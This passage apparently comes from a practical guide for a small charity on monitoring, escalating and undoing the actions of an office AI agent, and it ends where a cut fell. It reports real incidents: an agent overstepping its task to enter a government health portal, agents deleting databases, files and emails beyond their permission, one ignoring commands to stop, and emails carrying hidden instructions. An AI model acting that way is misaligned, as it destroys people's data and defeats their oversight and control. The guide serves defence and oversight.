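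The log also records staff activity, including when a caseworker was working, what she asked the agent to do and how quickly she approved its requests. Quick approvals can reveal that she isn't reading the requests, but a manager could also use the times to compare how hard people work. Staff who expect this may paste client details into a private chatbot instead of using the official agent, leaving the charity with no log. The charity should tell staff what it records and why. Managers can see approval times as team averages, and look at one person's entries only to investigate an incident or discuss the results of a planted-error test.

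### Who checks the example charity's agent

COSO separates configuring an AI system from approving its output. That separation should extend to monitoring, because whoever sets up the agent could also switch off an inconvenient alert. Reviewers also need permission to see the underlying records, so caseworkers should check client work and finance staff should check the accounts.

| Check | Who does it | How often |
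|---|---|---|
| Live rules and comparisons | Software, which alerts a named person | All the time |
| 75 random entries, mostly from client work | Five caseworkers, who read 15 each from colleagues' tasks | Weekly |
| Sent emails against approvals | The office manager | Weekly |
| Supplier changes and blocked attempts in the accounts | The director | Weekly |
| Bank statement against the accounts | The finance officer, with a second person reviewing the result | Monthly |
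| Tokens, alert settings and access to the log | A trustee, with help from the office manager | Quarterly |

The weekly sample takes each caseworker about 15 minutes. If an entry doesn't make sense, she should open the original email and the client's record instead of asking the agent what happened.

The charity should also test the alerts, because a month without alerts could mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor has stopped working. Once a quarter, the office manager can use the agent's account to try to open a protected record that contains only invented details. The database should block the attempt, the log should record it, and the named person should receive an alert.

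## Who is called when something looks wrong, and who must be told?

The charity's escalation path has to name the person who answers each kind of alert, a deputy in case that person doesn't answer, and anyone outside the charity who must be told. The charity doesn't need a separate plan for AI, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to handle AI security, including incident response, within their existing security arrangements. Staff can therefore use the same call list for a problem with the agent as for a lost laptop or a suspicious email.

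### What starts an escalation

Some alarms will come from software, such as the rule that detects an attempt to open a protected record. Others will come from people. A client may phone to ask why she received a letter about somebody else's debt, or the bank may query a payment.

Charity Digital's *The risks of agentic AI* suggests that the agent itself should ask for help when it is unsure of the next step or notices a significant change in the data. If the number of gifts in the donor database doubles overnight, for example, the agent should stop writing thank-you letters and ask whether somebody imported the same file twice. This works when the agent is unsure, but an agent that has followed a hidden instruction may not detect a problem, so the charity can't rely on it to report every one.

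Staff shouldn't need proof before they escalate a concern. "I don't understand why it did that" is reason enough, because someone can find the explanation in the log later.

### How serious is it, and how fast must someone answer?

Three levels are probably enough for a charity with 15 staff.

| Level | Typical signs | A person answers within | What the agent does meanwhile | Who takes charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
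| Minor | Staff can correct the problem that day, and nothing has left the charity | The same working day | Holds the task in question | The named person for the system |
| Serious | One person's details have gone astray, or a safeguard has blocked repeated attempts | One working hour | Stops using the affected system | The named person, who tells the director that day |
| Emergency | Money has left without approval, someone may be in danger, many records have leaked, or a thief may have a token | 15 minutes, at any hour | Stops completely | The director, who tells a trustee |

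Anyone can raise an incident's severity level, but only the person in charge can lower it. If staff don't yet know whether one record has leaked or a thousand, they should assume a thousand.

While the agent is holding an item, it must not start new work on it, retry it or look for another way to complete it. If the agent stops halfway through a batch of 30 records, the connector's log should show which changes went through. A person takes over any work due that day, such as a client's appeal to a benefits office, because it can't wait for an investigation.

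Responding within fifteen minutes at any hour is a heavy demand on a small charity. The charity can reduce the burden by switching the agent off whenever the office is closed, so that few alerts come at night. An alert about the bank account or a stolen token still has to reach someone. If the director has an 80% chance of answering on a Friday evening, one such alert in five will go unanswered. If it then passes to two more people who are equally likely to answer, the chance that all three miss it falls to 0.8%. The real figure will be higher, because a single event, such as a staff party, may keep all three from answering.

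### A named person for each system

Each system needs one person responsible for it and a deputy who covers absences. If five people receive an alert and none is responsible, each may assume somebody else has dealt with it.

| System | Named person | Deputy | What either may decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Office manager | A senior caseworker | Disconnect the agent, hold its drafts, and ask a recipient to delete an email |
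| Client database | A senior caseworker | Office manager | Close records to the agent and warn a client who may be at risk |
| Donor database | Fundraiser | Office manager | Close the donor file to the agent and hold a mailing |
| Accounting package and bank | Finance officer | Director | Put bills on hold and ask the bank to block payments |

A deputy takes over the power to stop things but not to approve them. When the finance officer is on holiday, a trustee should approve the bills, because the director already releases the payments.

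The director decides whether to notify a regulator, an insurer or a funder, and consults a trustee if there is time. Nobody should wait for her permission to phone the bank or to warn a client who is in danger.

### Anyone can pause the agent, but few can restart it

Every member of staff and every volunteer should be able to pause the agent. They need a control outside the agent, because typing "stop" in the chat window only sends the model another request. At 50 actions an hour, the agent could take another 25 while a volunteer spends half an hour looking for a manager. If staff wrongly paused it for an hour three times a month, it would lose only about 2% of its 160 working hours.

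People also have to believe that they won't get into trouble for reporting a concern. If a manager complains about a false alarm, employees will probably not report their next concern. ICO's *Personal data breaches*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends a culture in which employees feel able to report near misses.

Restarting the agent is riskier than stopping it because a restart gives the agent its access back. If someone has stolen its token, restarting too soon also restores the thief's access. The person who restarts it should be able to say whether the cause was an error, a hidden instruction or a theft, and what has changed since. After a minor problem, the system's named person can decide to restart it. After a serious problem, the director should also agree, and after an emergency, both the director and a trustee should agree. The person with the longest backlog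 should not be one of those deciding, because they have the strongest reason to believe that the problem is over.

### An odd draft reply

A caseworker opens a draft reply to a client who had asked about opening hours. The draft gives the hours but also includes a request for the client to confirm her date of birth and bank. The caseworker hasn't sent it, so this is a minor problem. She pauses the task, keeps the draft as evidence and tells the office manager.

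The office manager opens the email that prompted the draft. If it contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants, somebody has tried to manipulate the agent, and the level rises to serious. The office manager disconnects the agent from the mailbox and searches for the same sentence in other recent emails, because the attacker may have sent several.

If the email is ordinary, the agent may have copied the question from a template for new clients. The office manager corrects the template, checks the other drafts that used it and restarts the task before lunch. Nobody outside the charity needs to be told, because no data has left it and no client has seen the draft.

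### A client record sent to the wrong person

On a Thursday afternoon the agent drafts an email to Mrs Khan and attaches an appointment summary that belongs to the other Mrs Khan. A caseworker misses the mistake and sends the email. At four o'clock the recipient replies that the summary isn't hers.

The caseworker pauses the agent's use of the client database and phones the senior caseworker responsible for it. They ask the recipient not to forward the email, to delete it, and to confirm that she has. They also check the log for other attachments that day, in case the agent has mixed up other clients too.

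Next they consider what the recipient has learned. The ICO lists sending data to the wrong recipient as a personal data breach, but the charity's duties depend on the risk to the person concerned. In one ICO example, a medical professional sends the wrong records to another professional, who reports the error immediately and deletes them securely. The ICO considers a risk unlikely, so nobody has to notify the patient. A member of the public has no professional duty of confidence, and the summary may mention debts, so the charity should be slower to conclude that a risk is unlikely.

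If the charity thinks a risk is likely, it has 72 hours to tell the regulator. The period began at four on Thursday, when the reply made clear what had happened. Weekend hours count, so it ends at four on Sunday. The director should send a first report on Friday.

The case becomes an emergency if the summary shows the address of a woman who has left a violent partner and the recipient knows the partner's family. The senior caseworker phones her at once, before anyone fills in a form, on a number she has said is safe. The woman needs to know what the email revealed, what it could lead to, what the charity has done about it and whom she can call.

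### An unapproved payment on a Friday evening

At 6.20 on a Friday evening the bank's alert shows that £4,800 has left the account, and no approval matches the payment. The agent has no power to pay anyone, so something the charity relied on has failed. Software pauses the agent completely and alerts the director, who is on a train without a signal. At 6.35 the alert goes to the finance officer.

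She phones the bank first, on the number printed on the charity's bank card. Most instant payments in the UK arrive within seconds, so it is probably too late to cancel this one, but the bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money before somebody moves it on. She also asks the bank to block all further payments. The bank can act without knowing whether the agent, an add-on or a thief was responsible, so she doesn't spend the evening trying to find out.

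She then phones the treasurer, a trustee. The bank's records show that the payment went out under the director's login, so the treasurer leads the investigation until it is clear how that happened. The director may have done nothing wrong, but someone else should establish that.

On Saturday the finance officer and the treasurer check every payment since the last reconciliation. If they suspect fraud, they report it to Report Fraud, the UK's fraud and cybercrime reporting service, obtain a crime reference number and notify the insurer. If they find that a payment add-on has paid a genuine supplier twice, there is no crime to report, and on Monday the finance officer can ask for a refund.

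It is less certain whether the bank would have to refund a fraudulent payment. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse many customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers charities with an annual income below £1 million, which includes this one, at £900,000. Separate rules cover payments that the customer never authorised. Both sets of rules are based on whether a person agreed to the payment, and it isn't obvious which rules, if either, would apply to a payment started by the customer's own AI agent.

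### Whom to tell outside the charity

The table applies to a charity in England or Wales. Where the law sets no deadline, the times are sensible targets.

| Whom to tell | When | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Money has left without approval, or someone may have the charity's login | Immediately |
| People affected | A data breach is likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay |
| ICO | A data breach is likely to put people at risk | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
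| Report Fraud, or the police for theft | The charity suspects a crime | The same day |
| Charity Commission | The incident is serious for this charity | Promptly |
| AI and software suppliers | Their product may have failed, or a token may have leaked | The same day |
| Insurer | The incident could lead to a claim | Within the time the policy sets |
| Funders | Their money is affected, or the grant agreement requires it | Within the time the agreement sets |

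The charity should give suppliers the task number and times but no client details, and ask them to preserve their own records, which they might otherwise delete after a few weeks. It should also phone the insurer before it hires a specialist or admits fault to anyone, because many policies require the insurer's consent.

**Data protection in the UK.** A report to the ICO describes the breach, the approximate number of people and records involved, the likely consequences and what the organisation is doing about it. If the charity doesn't know all this within 72 hours, it can report what it has and send the rest later. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it decides not to report. Changing or losing personal data can also be a breach, so if an agent overwrites 200 addresses, the charity may have to report it even though nobody outside has seen them. Failing to report when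 required can lead to a fine of up to £8.7 million or 2% of global turnover. The ICO's *Reporting processes*, updated after the 2025 changes to data protection law took effect, still gives the limit as 72 hours.

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets the same 72-hour limit for reporting a breach to the regulator, and Article 34 requires organisations to tell people when a breach is likely to put them at high risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches. A charity with clients in the EU should check whether that proposal has become law before relying on either limit.

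The United States has no single federal law that sets every organisation a deadline for telling people about a data breach. All 50 states have their own breach laws, and the law that applies usually depends on where the affected person lives. California and New York both give organisations 30 days to tell residents, while Texas allows 60. These laws mostly cover particular combinations of data, such as a name with a social security number, so an email that reveals someone's debts might not trigger them. Health providers and insurers have a separate federal limit of 60 days.

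### When a charity must report a serious incident

The Charity Commission's guidance for England and Wales, *How to report a serious incident in your charity*, defines a serious incident as one that causes or risks significant harm to people, money, property, or the charity's work or reputation. What counts as significant depends on the charity's size and circumstances. Trustees can delegate the reporting, but they remain responsible for it.

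The guide figure for reporting a loss that doesn't involve a crime is £25,000, or 20% of the charity's income if that is lower. For the example charity, 20% of income is £180,000, so the £25,000 figure applies, and a £4,800 payment made twice by mistake would normally fall below it. Fraud has no minimum figure, and the Charity Commission expects charities to report nearly all criminal activity, with exceptions for cases such as a single theft of a very small sum. A theft of £4,800 is therefore likely to be reportable, especially if the money came from a grant. Several small frauds can also be reportable when taken together, because they may be a sign of weak controls.

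A significant data breach is reportable too. Sending one appointment time to the wrong person probably isn't significant, but disclosing the address of a woman in hiding probably is. If the trustees decide not to report, they should write down why, because the Charity Commission may ask later. If they do report, they should leave names out of the first report.

Reporting an incident to one authority doesn't remove the duty to report it to another. A charity that has reported to the ICO and to Report Fraud must still tell the Charity Commission, without waiting for an arrest. Charities with an income over £25,000 also have to declare each year that they have reported every serious incident, and a false declaration is an offence.

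Trustees may have to report a failure at another company that handles client records for their charity, because the Charity Commission's *Reporting a serious incident in your charity when it involves a partner* counts sub-contractors as partners.

US nonprofits have no direct equivalent. Those that file the full annual tax return, Form 990, must disclose any significant diversion of assets, including theft. A diversion is significant if it exceeds the lowest of $250,000, 5% of gross receipts and 5% of total assets. Recipients of federal grants must also promptly disclose credible evidence of certain crimes connected with the award, including fraud.

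### What the EU AI Act requires of users

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses an AI system in its work is a "deployer". Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants and deciding, on behalf of a public authority, who qualifies for public benefits. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

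From then on, a deployer of a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and give trained people the authority to oversee the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. After a serious incident, such as grave harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights law, it must tell the supplier immediately and then the authorities.

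Drafting replies and coding invoices are unlikely to count as high-risk. If the example charity asked the agent to rank applicants for a caseworker's job, that use would be high-risk. The Act generally doesn't apply to a UK charity, but it can if people in the EU use the system's output.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that weren't public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government and that the way it did so was unacceptable.

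OpenAI was testing an unreleased model that lacked some of its usual safeguards. The agent was supposed to research spending on medicines for skin conditions using published figures. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that its models accessed government websites in unauthorised ways. Nobody has reported finding that the agent opened individual medical records.

The dates below come mainly from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

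| Date, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
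| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the four weeks between its discovery and its email to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The email was still incomplete. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys), but by late September the company's statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports. The agency needed this detail early more than any other, because someone who knows that keys may be exposed can replace them that day.

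The choice of recipient caused a further delay. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" to a mailbox where members of the public report security weaknesses. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later explained that staff had seen the issue as technical and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Services Australia's team also treated the email as a technical matter at first. The team checked the mailbox once a day, and a weekend passed before it began to test the claim.

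Kwon told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He said the company now notifies affected organisations immediately and sends updates. KBC reports that OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours.

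The agency had not noticed the intrusion on its own. Kwon agrees in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that it might have gone undiscovered without the email. The government will also investigate why its systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

A 72-hour rule for personal data might not have helped, because the files apparently contained no personal information. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would support.

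The example charity could easily repeat Services Australia's part in this. Its public email address is the enquiries mailbox, which its agent sorts. If a supplier wrote there to report a leaked token, the agent might file the warning with the newsletters. The charity should give every supplier a phone number and the address of a separate mailbox that two people read and the agent can't open. When the charity has to warn somebody else, it should phone a named person, say plainly that there has been an incident, and list what it doesn't yet know.

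### Who answers for what an agent does

An AI agent can't be sued or fined, because the law doesn't recognise it as a person. Courts have so far held the organisation that deployed the software responsible.

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could book a flight and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. This contradicted another page on the website, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer and, as the tribunal understood the argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest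 and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But by the same reasoning, a charity that is responsible for what its software tells a client would struggle to deny responsibility for an email the software sends or a booking it makes in the charity's name.

Two weeks later, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result in a case that didn't involve a chatbot. A business information service had used software to process public notices automatically, and the software wrongly reported that a firm was to be struck off for having no assets. The court held the service responsible, even though no employee had made the mistake.

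An agent may also commit its user to a contract. In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. A charity that lets an agent accept a supplier's quotation could therefore owe the quoted amount. This is a good reason to let the agent collect quotations but not accept them.

Suppliers may also be held responsible. In *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The court accepted that Workday might be liable as an agent acting on the employers' behalf. It did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred, and it did not excuse the employers.

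Criminal responsibility is less settled, because unauthorised access offences often depend on what a person knew or intended. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told its agent to break into the Medicare portal. ITPro reports that an Australian taskforce is examining whether anyone committed an offence and whether existing law suits such cases.

In a charity, final responsibility lies with the board of trustees. Charity Digital says this includes the consequences of what an agent decides and does on the charity's behalf.

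### What a supplier's contract leaves with the charity

Standard software contracts often limit the supplier's total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the example charity pays £150 a month for its agent, that limit is £1,800, so a £4,800 loss would leave the charity at least £3,000 short even if it proved that the supplier was at fault. These contracts also tend to exclude indirect losses, such as donations lost after bad publicity, and to make the customer responsible for checking the AI's output.

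Courts in England can strike out some of these limits if they are unreasonable, but a charity would have to spend money on a legal claim to find out. The charity can't transfer to the supplier the duties it owes to regulators and clients. A contract might oblige the supplier to pay for letters to 300 clients, but the charity still has to make sure the clients receive them.

A small customer will rarely get the limit raised, but it has a better chance of agreeing terms on information. Under UK data protection law, a supplier that handles personal data for the charity must report a breach to it "without undue delay". That phrase is open to interpretation, so the charity can ask for a fixed deadline of 24 hours, as well as the name of someone to phone and a promise to preserve logs. Under European guidelines that the ICO still considers relevant, an organisation counts as aware of a supplier's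 breach once the supplier has told it. The charity's 72 hours therefore don't start until then, but a slow supplier still delays any warning to the charity's clients.

Insurance may cover part of what the contract doesn't. A policy written for break-ins might not cover an agent that used its own valid access, and one written for fraud might not cover a mistake. Before connecting the agent, the finance officer should describe the three cases above to the insurer and ask for a written answer on each.

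## How is the system stopped and the damage undone?

Once somebody has raised the alarm, the charity has to stop its agent before it repairs anything. If staff correct records while the agent still has access, it may change them again. If they restore a backup before copying the log, they may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. A safe order of work is:

1. Pause the agent with a control outside the chat window.
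2. Revoke its tokens and end its login sessions.
3. Stop queued jobs, scheduled messages and any sub-agents it has started.
4. Copy the logs, the agent's conversation and the affected records as they now stand.
5. List what the agent changed, and who has edited the same records since.
6. Restore what staff can reverse, and offset the rest.
7. Check the result in the target system.
8. Restart the agent with less access than before.

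The first three steps should take minutes, and staff should be able to follow them from a one-page sheet. The others may take days.

### Why closing the chat window may stop nothing

An office agent often runs on its supplier's computers, and the chat window only displays its work. Suppose the fundraiser has approved 30 thank-you emails and notices after 12 have gone out that the gift amounts are wrong. If she closes the window, the connector will still send the other 18, so she has to pause it or empty its queue.

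Typing "stop" may not work either. The Meta researcher's agent went on deleting and archiving hundreds of emails despite her commands to stop, according to Channel 24's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, a Russian-language news report.

An agent can also keep its access for a time after staff revoke a token. Many services issue a short-lived token for making calls and a longer-lived one for obtaining replacements. Cancelling the longer-lived token prevents replacements, but some systems will accept the current short-lived token until it expires. If it has an hour left, the charity's agent could take another 50 actions. Staff can prevent this by disabling the agent's account in the client database itself.

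A browser session may stay logged in after a password change, so staff should also use the service's "sign out everywhere" option. They can then confirm that the agent has lost access by using its account to try a harmless lookup, which should fail.

The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some agents can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. If a sub-agent has its own token, it can keep working after staff cancel the main agent's token. Staff also have to cancel scheduled emails and payments separately, because the mail provider and the bank already hold them.

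### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a login key that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions across the whole account.

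The agent sent a single request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's system required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. It held both the live database and PocketOS's own backups.

The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

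Nobody could have paused the system in time, but a delay on deletion would have helped. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that volumes deleted through the company's dashboard already remained recoverable for 48 hours, while deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

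Even a 48-hour recovery period can be too short. If an agent deletes a database at 4pm on a Friday, the period ends at 4pm on Sunday, before a charity that closes for the weekend has reopened. Alerts about large deletions therefore have to reach someone at the weekend.

Abdelwahab also warns that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, sometimes making things worse as it tries to fix it. A person should therefore direct the repair.

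### How much of PocketOS's data came back

Reports conflict partly because they describe different days. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* describes Crane working from the three-month-old backup and recent transaction statements. That matches his post on Saturday, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything more.

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Cooper confirmed this to ABC News. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

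The three-month loss was therefore temporary. Railway says everything was recovered, and Crane's own statements are consistent with that. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

PocketOS couldn't have counted on this rescue. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, 11 days earlier. In the help thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same help as PocketOS. Staff answered that its case was "very different", because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume. A supplier's emergency copies may cover only some kinds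 of loss, so a charity should ask which ones before it needs the copies.

### The lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished edit weeks before broadcast. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the season, according to Tom's Hardware (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

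The public evidence doesn't establish who or what deleted the files. TV4 says the production company's backup system failed but the raw footage survived. Editors now have to recut the whole season. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.

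A working backup would have saved the television company's edit, whether an agent or an employee caused the loss. The company had only its source material, like a charity that has to rebuild client records from old emails and paper forms. PocketOS had a recoverable copy, and the restore took half an hour once the right person was involved.

### What staff can undo, and for how long

An agent's context, the text it is working from, is easy to rewind, but its effects on other systems may not be. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes this distinction and classifies actions by whether another action can exactly reverse them. *Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts actions into those that can be reversed, those that can only be offset by a further action, and those that are irreversible. It also warns against an "undo" button that hides what it can't undo.

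A deleted email may be recoverable this week but not next month. The recovery periods below are common defaults, but they vary with the supplier, the plan and the administrator's settings, so the charity should confirm its own.

| Action | Type | Usual time to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a client record | Reversible if the database keeps old versions | As long as the old versions or a suitable backup last |
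| Post an entry in the accounts | Reversible by a second entry | No fixed limit, but harder after the year's accounts are final |
| Delete an email in Gmail | Reversible for a time | 30 days in the trash, then about 25 more through an administrator |
| Delete an email in Microsoft 365 | Reversible for a time | 14 days after it leaves Deleted Items, or up to 30 if an administrator extends the period |
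| Schedule a bank payment for a later date | Reversible for a time | Normally until the end of the working day before |
| Make an instant bank payment | Usually irreversible by the payer | None, though the bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money |
| Send an email to an outsider | Irreversible | None, apart from a delay of a few seconds if the sender has set one |

These periods apply only if the agent deletes things in the ordinary way. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that a venture capitalist asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. It used a system command that bypassed the trash, and neither his backup software nor ordinary recovery tools helped. He got the photos back only because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days. A charity should test how long it can recover what the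 agent's account deletes, since the period may be different for deletions by staff.

### Would a bank refund a payment made by an agent?

The example charity is small enough for the UK reimbursement scheme. But neither that scheme nor the separate rules on unauthorised payments was written with AI agents in mind, so the answers below are a cautious reading, and a bank or an ombudsman could disagree.

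| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent drafts a bill from a false invoice, and the director authorises the payment | The scheme should apply, because a criminal has deceived a person at the charity |
| A hidden instruction leads the agent to pay a criminal on its own | Unclear, because the charity gave the agent access but no person chose to make this payment |
| A thief uses a stolen login or token to make the payment | Probably an unauthorised payment, which the bank should refund unless the charity was grossly negligent |
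| The agent pays a genuine supplier twice | No refund from the bank, because there was no fraud, so the charity has to ask the supplier |

If it is unclear whether the charity authorised a payment, the bank could argue that the charity consented to whatever the agent did when it gave the agent its login, or that it broke its duty to keep the login safe. The charity would reply that it never agreed to this payment. Having the director authorise every payment avoids most of this dispute.

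### Backups that the agent cannot reach

A copy in the same place as the original may disappear with it. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. One test folder contained 614 shortcuts to his live files. When the agent cleaned out the folder, it followed the shortcuts and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the earlier versions of the files, which a program called Git had stored on the same computer. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it couldn't recover their contents.

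The charity should therefore keep backups under a separate account, with a login that neither the agent nor its connectors use. A synchronised folder is no substitute, because it copies deletions to every device.

Some storage services can also lock a backup so that nobody, including an administrator, can change or delete it for a set period. This protects it from a thief who has stolen the administrator's login. But the charity can't remove a client's details from a locked backup early, even if she asks. It could lock each copy for 35 days and keep a list of the record numbers that clients have asked it to delete. Staff would then delete those records again after any restore.

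The charity also has to choose how often to make backups and how long to keep them. If it makes a backup every midnight, it could lose 16 hours of work to a fault at four in the afternoon. If it keeps only seven daily backups and nobody notices the fault until the ninth day, every copy will contain it. Keeping 35 daily copies gives someone about five weeks to notice the fault.

**Testing a restore.** An intact backup can still fail to restore when it is needed. In another Railway help thread, *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, staff confirmed that a customer's backups were safe, but each restore created a volume that never connected to the database, and the system then deleted that volume.

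Once a quarter, the office manager could restore the latest client backup to a separate area. She should check that the restored copy has about 4,000 records, open 20 of them, and note how long the restore took. If the supplier doesn't let customers do this, she can ask it to restore one invented record. She should also ask whether the supplier can recover a single field or only the whole database.

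### When staff can only offset the harm

Some mistakes need a compensating action. If the agent charges the whole £4,800 leaflet order to the housing grant, the finance officer should keep the original entry and post a second one that moves £2,400 to general funds, so that an auditor can see both the mistake and the correction.

A wrong email is harder to offset. A correction can give a client the right appointment time, but it can't undo the disclosure of somebody else's debts to her. It can also repeat the disclosure if it quotes private details, so a caseworker should write it and send it only to people who received the original.

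Retrying an action that seems to have failed can make things worse. Suppose the connector tries to send a letter through the mail system and receives no reply. The letter may have gone out before the connection failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that retrying without checking creates a duplicate, and recommends treating the result as uncertain until the outside service provides evidence. Staff should check the sent mail before trying again, and the bank statement before repeating a payment.

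### Research on undo for agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people can often judge an action's result more easily than the code that will produce it. Their system, GoEx, carries out an action and then lets the user keep or undo it. It offers two ways to undo a change to a database.

GoEx has two ways to undo a change to a database. In the first, a language model writes a command that should reverse the change, and GoEx can test both this and the original command on a small invented database before the user decides. Other people can keep working, but the reversal may fail. In the second, the database holds the change open until the user accepts or cancels it. This guarantees that the user can cancel the change, but it slows performance and may make other users wait.

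GoEx can save a copy of an email before deleting it, but Patil and colleagues accept that sending an email "isn't really reversible". They suggest limiting the damage instead, for example by letting the agent read email but not send it. They do not report how often the model-written reversals work.

The evidence for STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is better, though its field is narrower. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in large cloud computing systems. The agents work in short stages and save a checkpoint before each one. If a repair leaves the system in a worse state, an undo agent reverses the recorded actions, starting with the latest, and the agents try something else. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents, and its developers credit much of this to undoing and retrying.

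This suits cloud faults because software can quickly measure whether a server has got worse. The charity has no similar way to measure whether a letter to Mrs Khan has made things worse, and once she has read it, nobody can take it back and try again.

*POLAR* (2026) points out that people can inspect a rollback like STRATUS's only after it has happened. POLAR works out the recovery steps beforehand and shows them to whoever is approving the action. The charity could use this idea without the software by showing the steps on its approval screen, for example "To undo: restore version 4 of this record".

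Rollback tools are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll anything back in only 27 of 435 works, about 6%. Ways to undo effects outside the agent, such as payments, were rarer still. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls rollback the most demanding of its six controls, because it needs saved checkpoints and a compensating action for each kind of change.

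*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares several recovery systems from 2026 and concludes that none of them removes the need to check what outside services have already done. One of them, Planarian, saves the state of local files and records an offsetting action for each remote change. When staff roll back a task, Planarian runs those actions, but a remote change is undone only if an offsetting action exists and succeeds. A charity that buys an agent with an "undo" feature should ask which connectors the feature covers.

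### Repairing 300 client records

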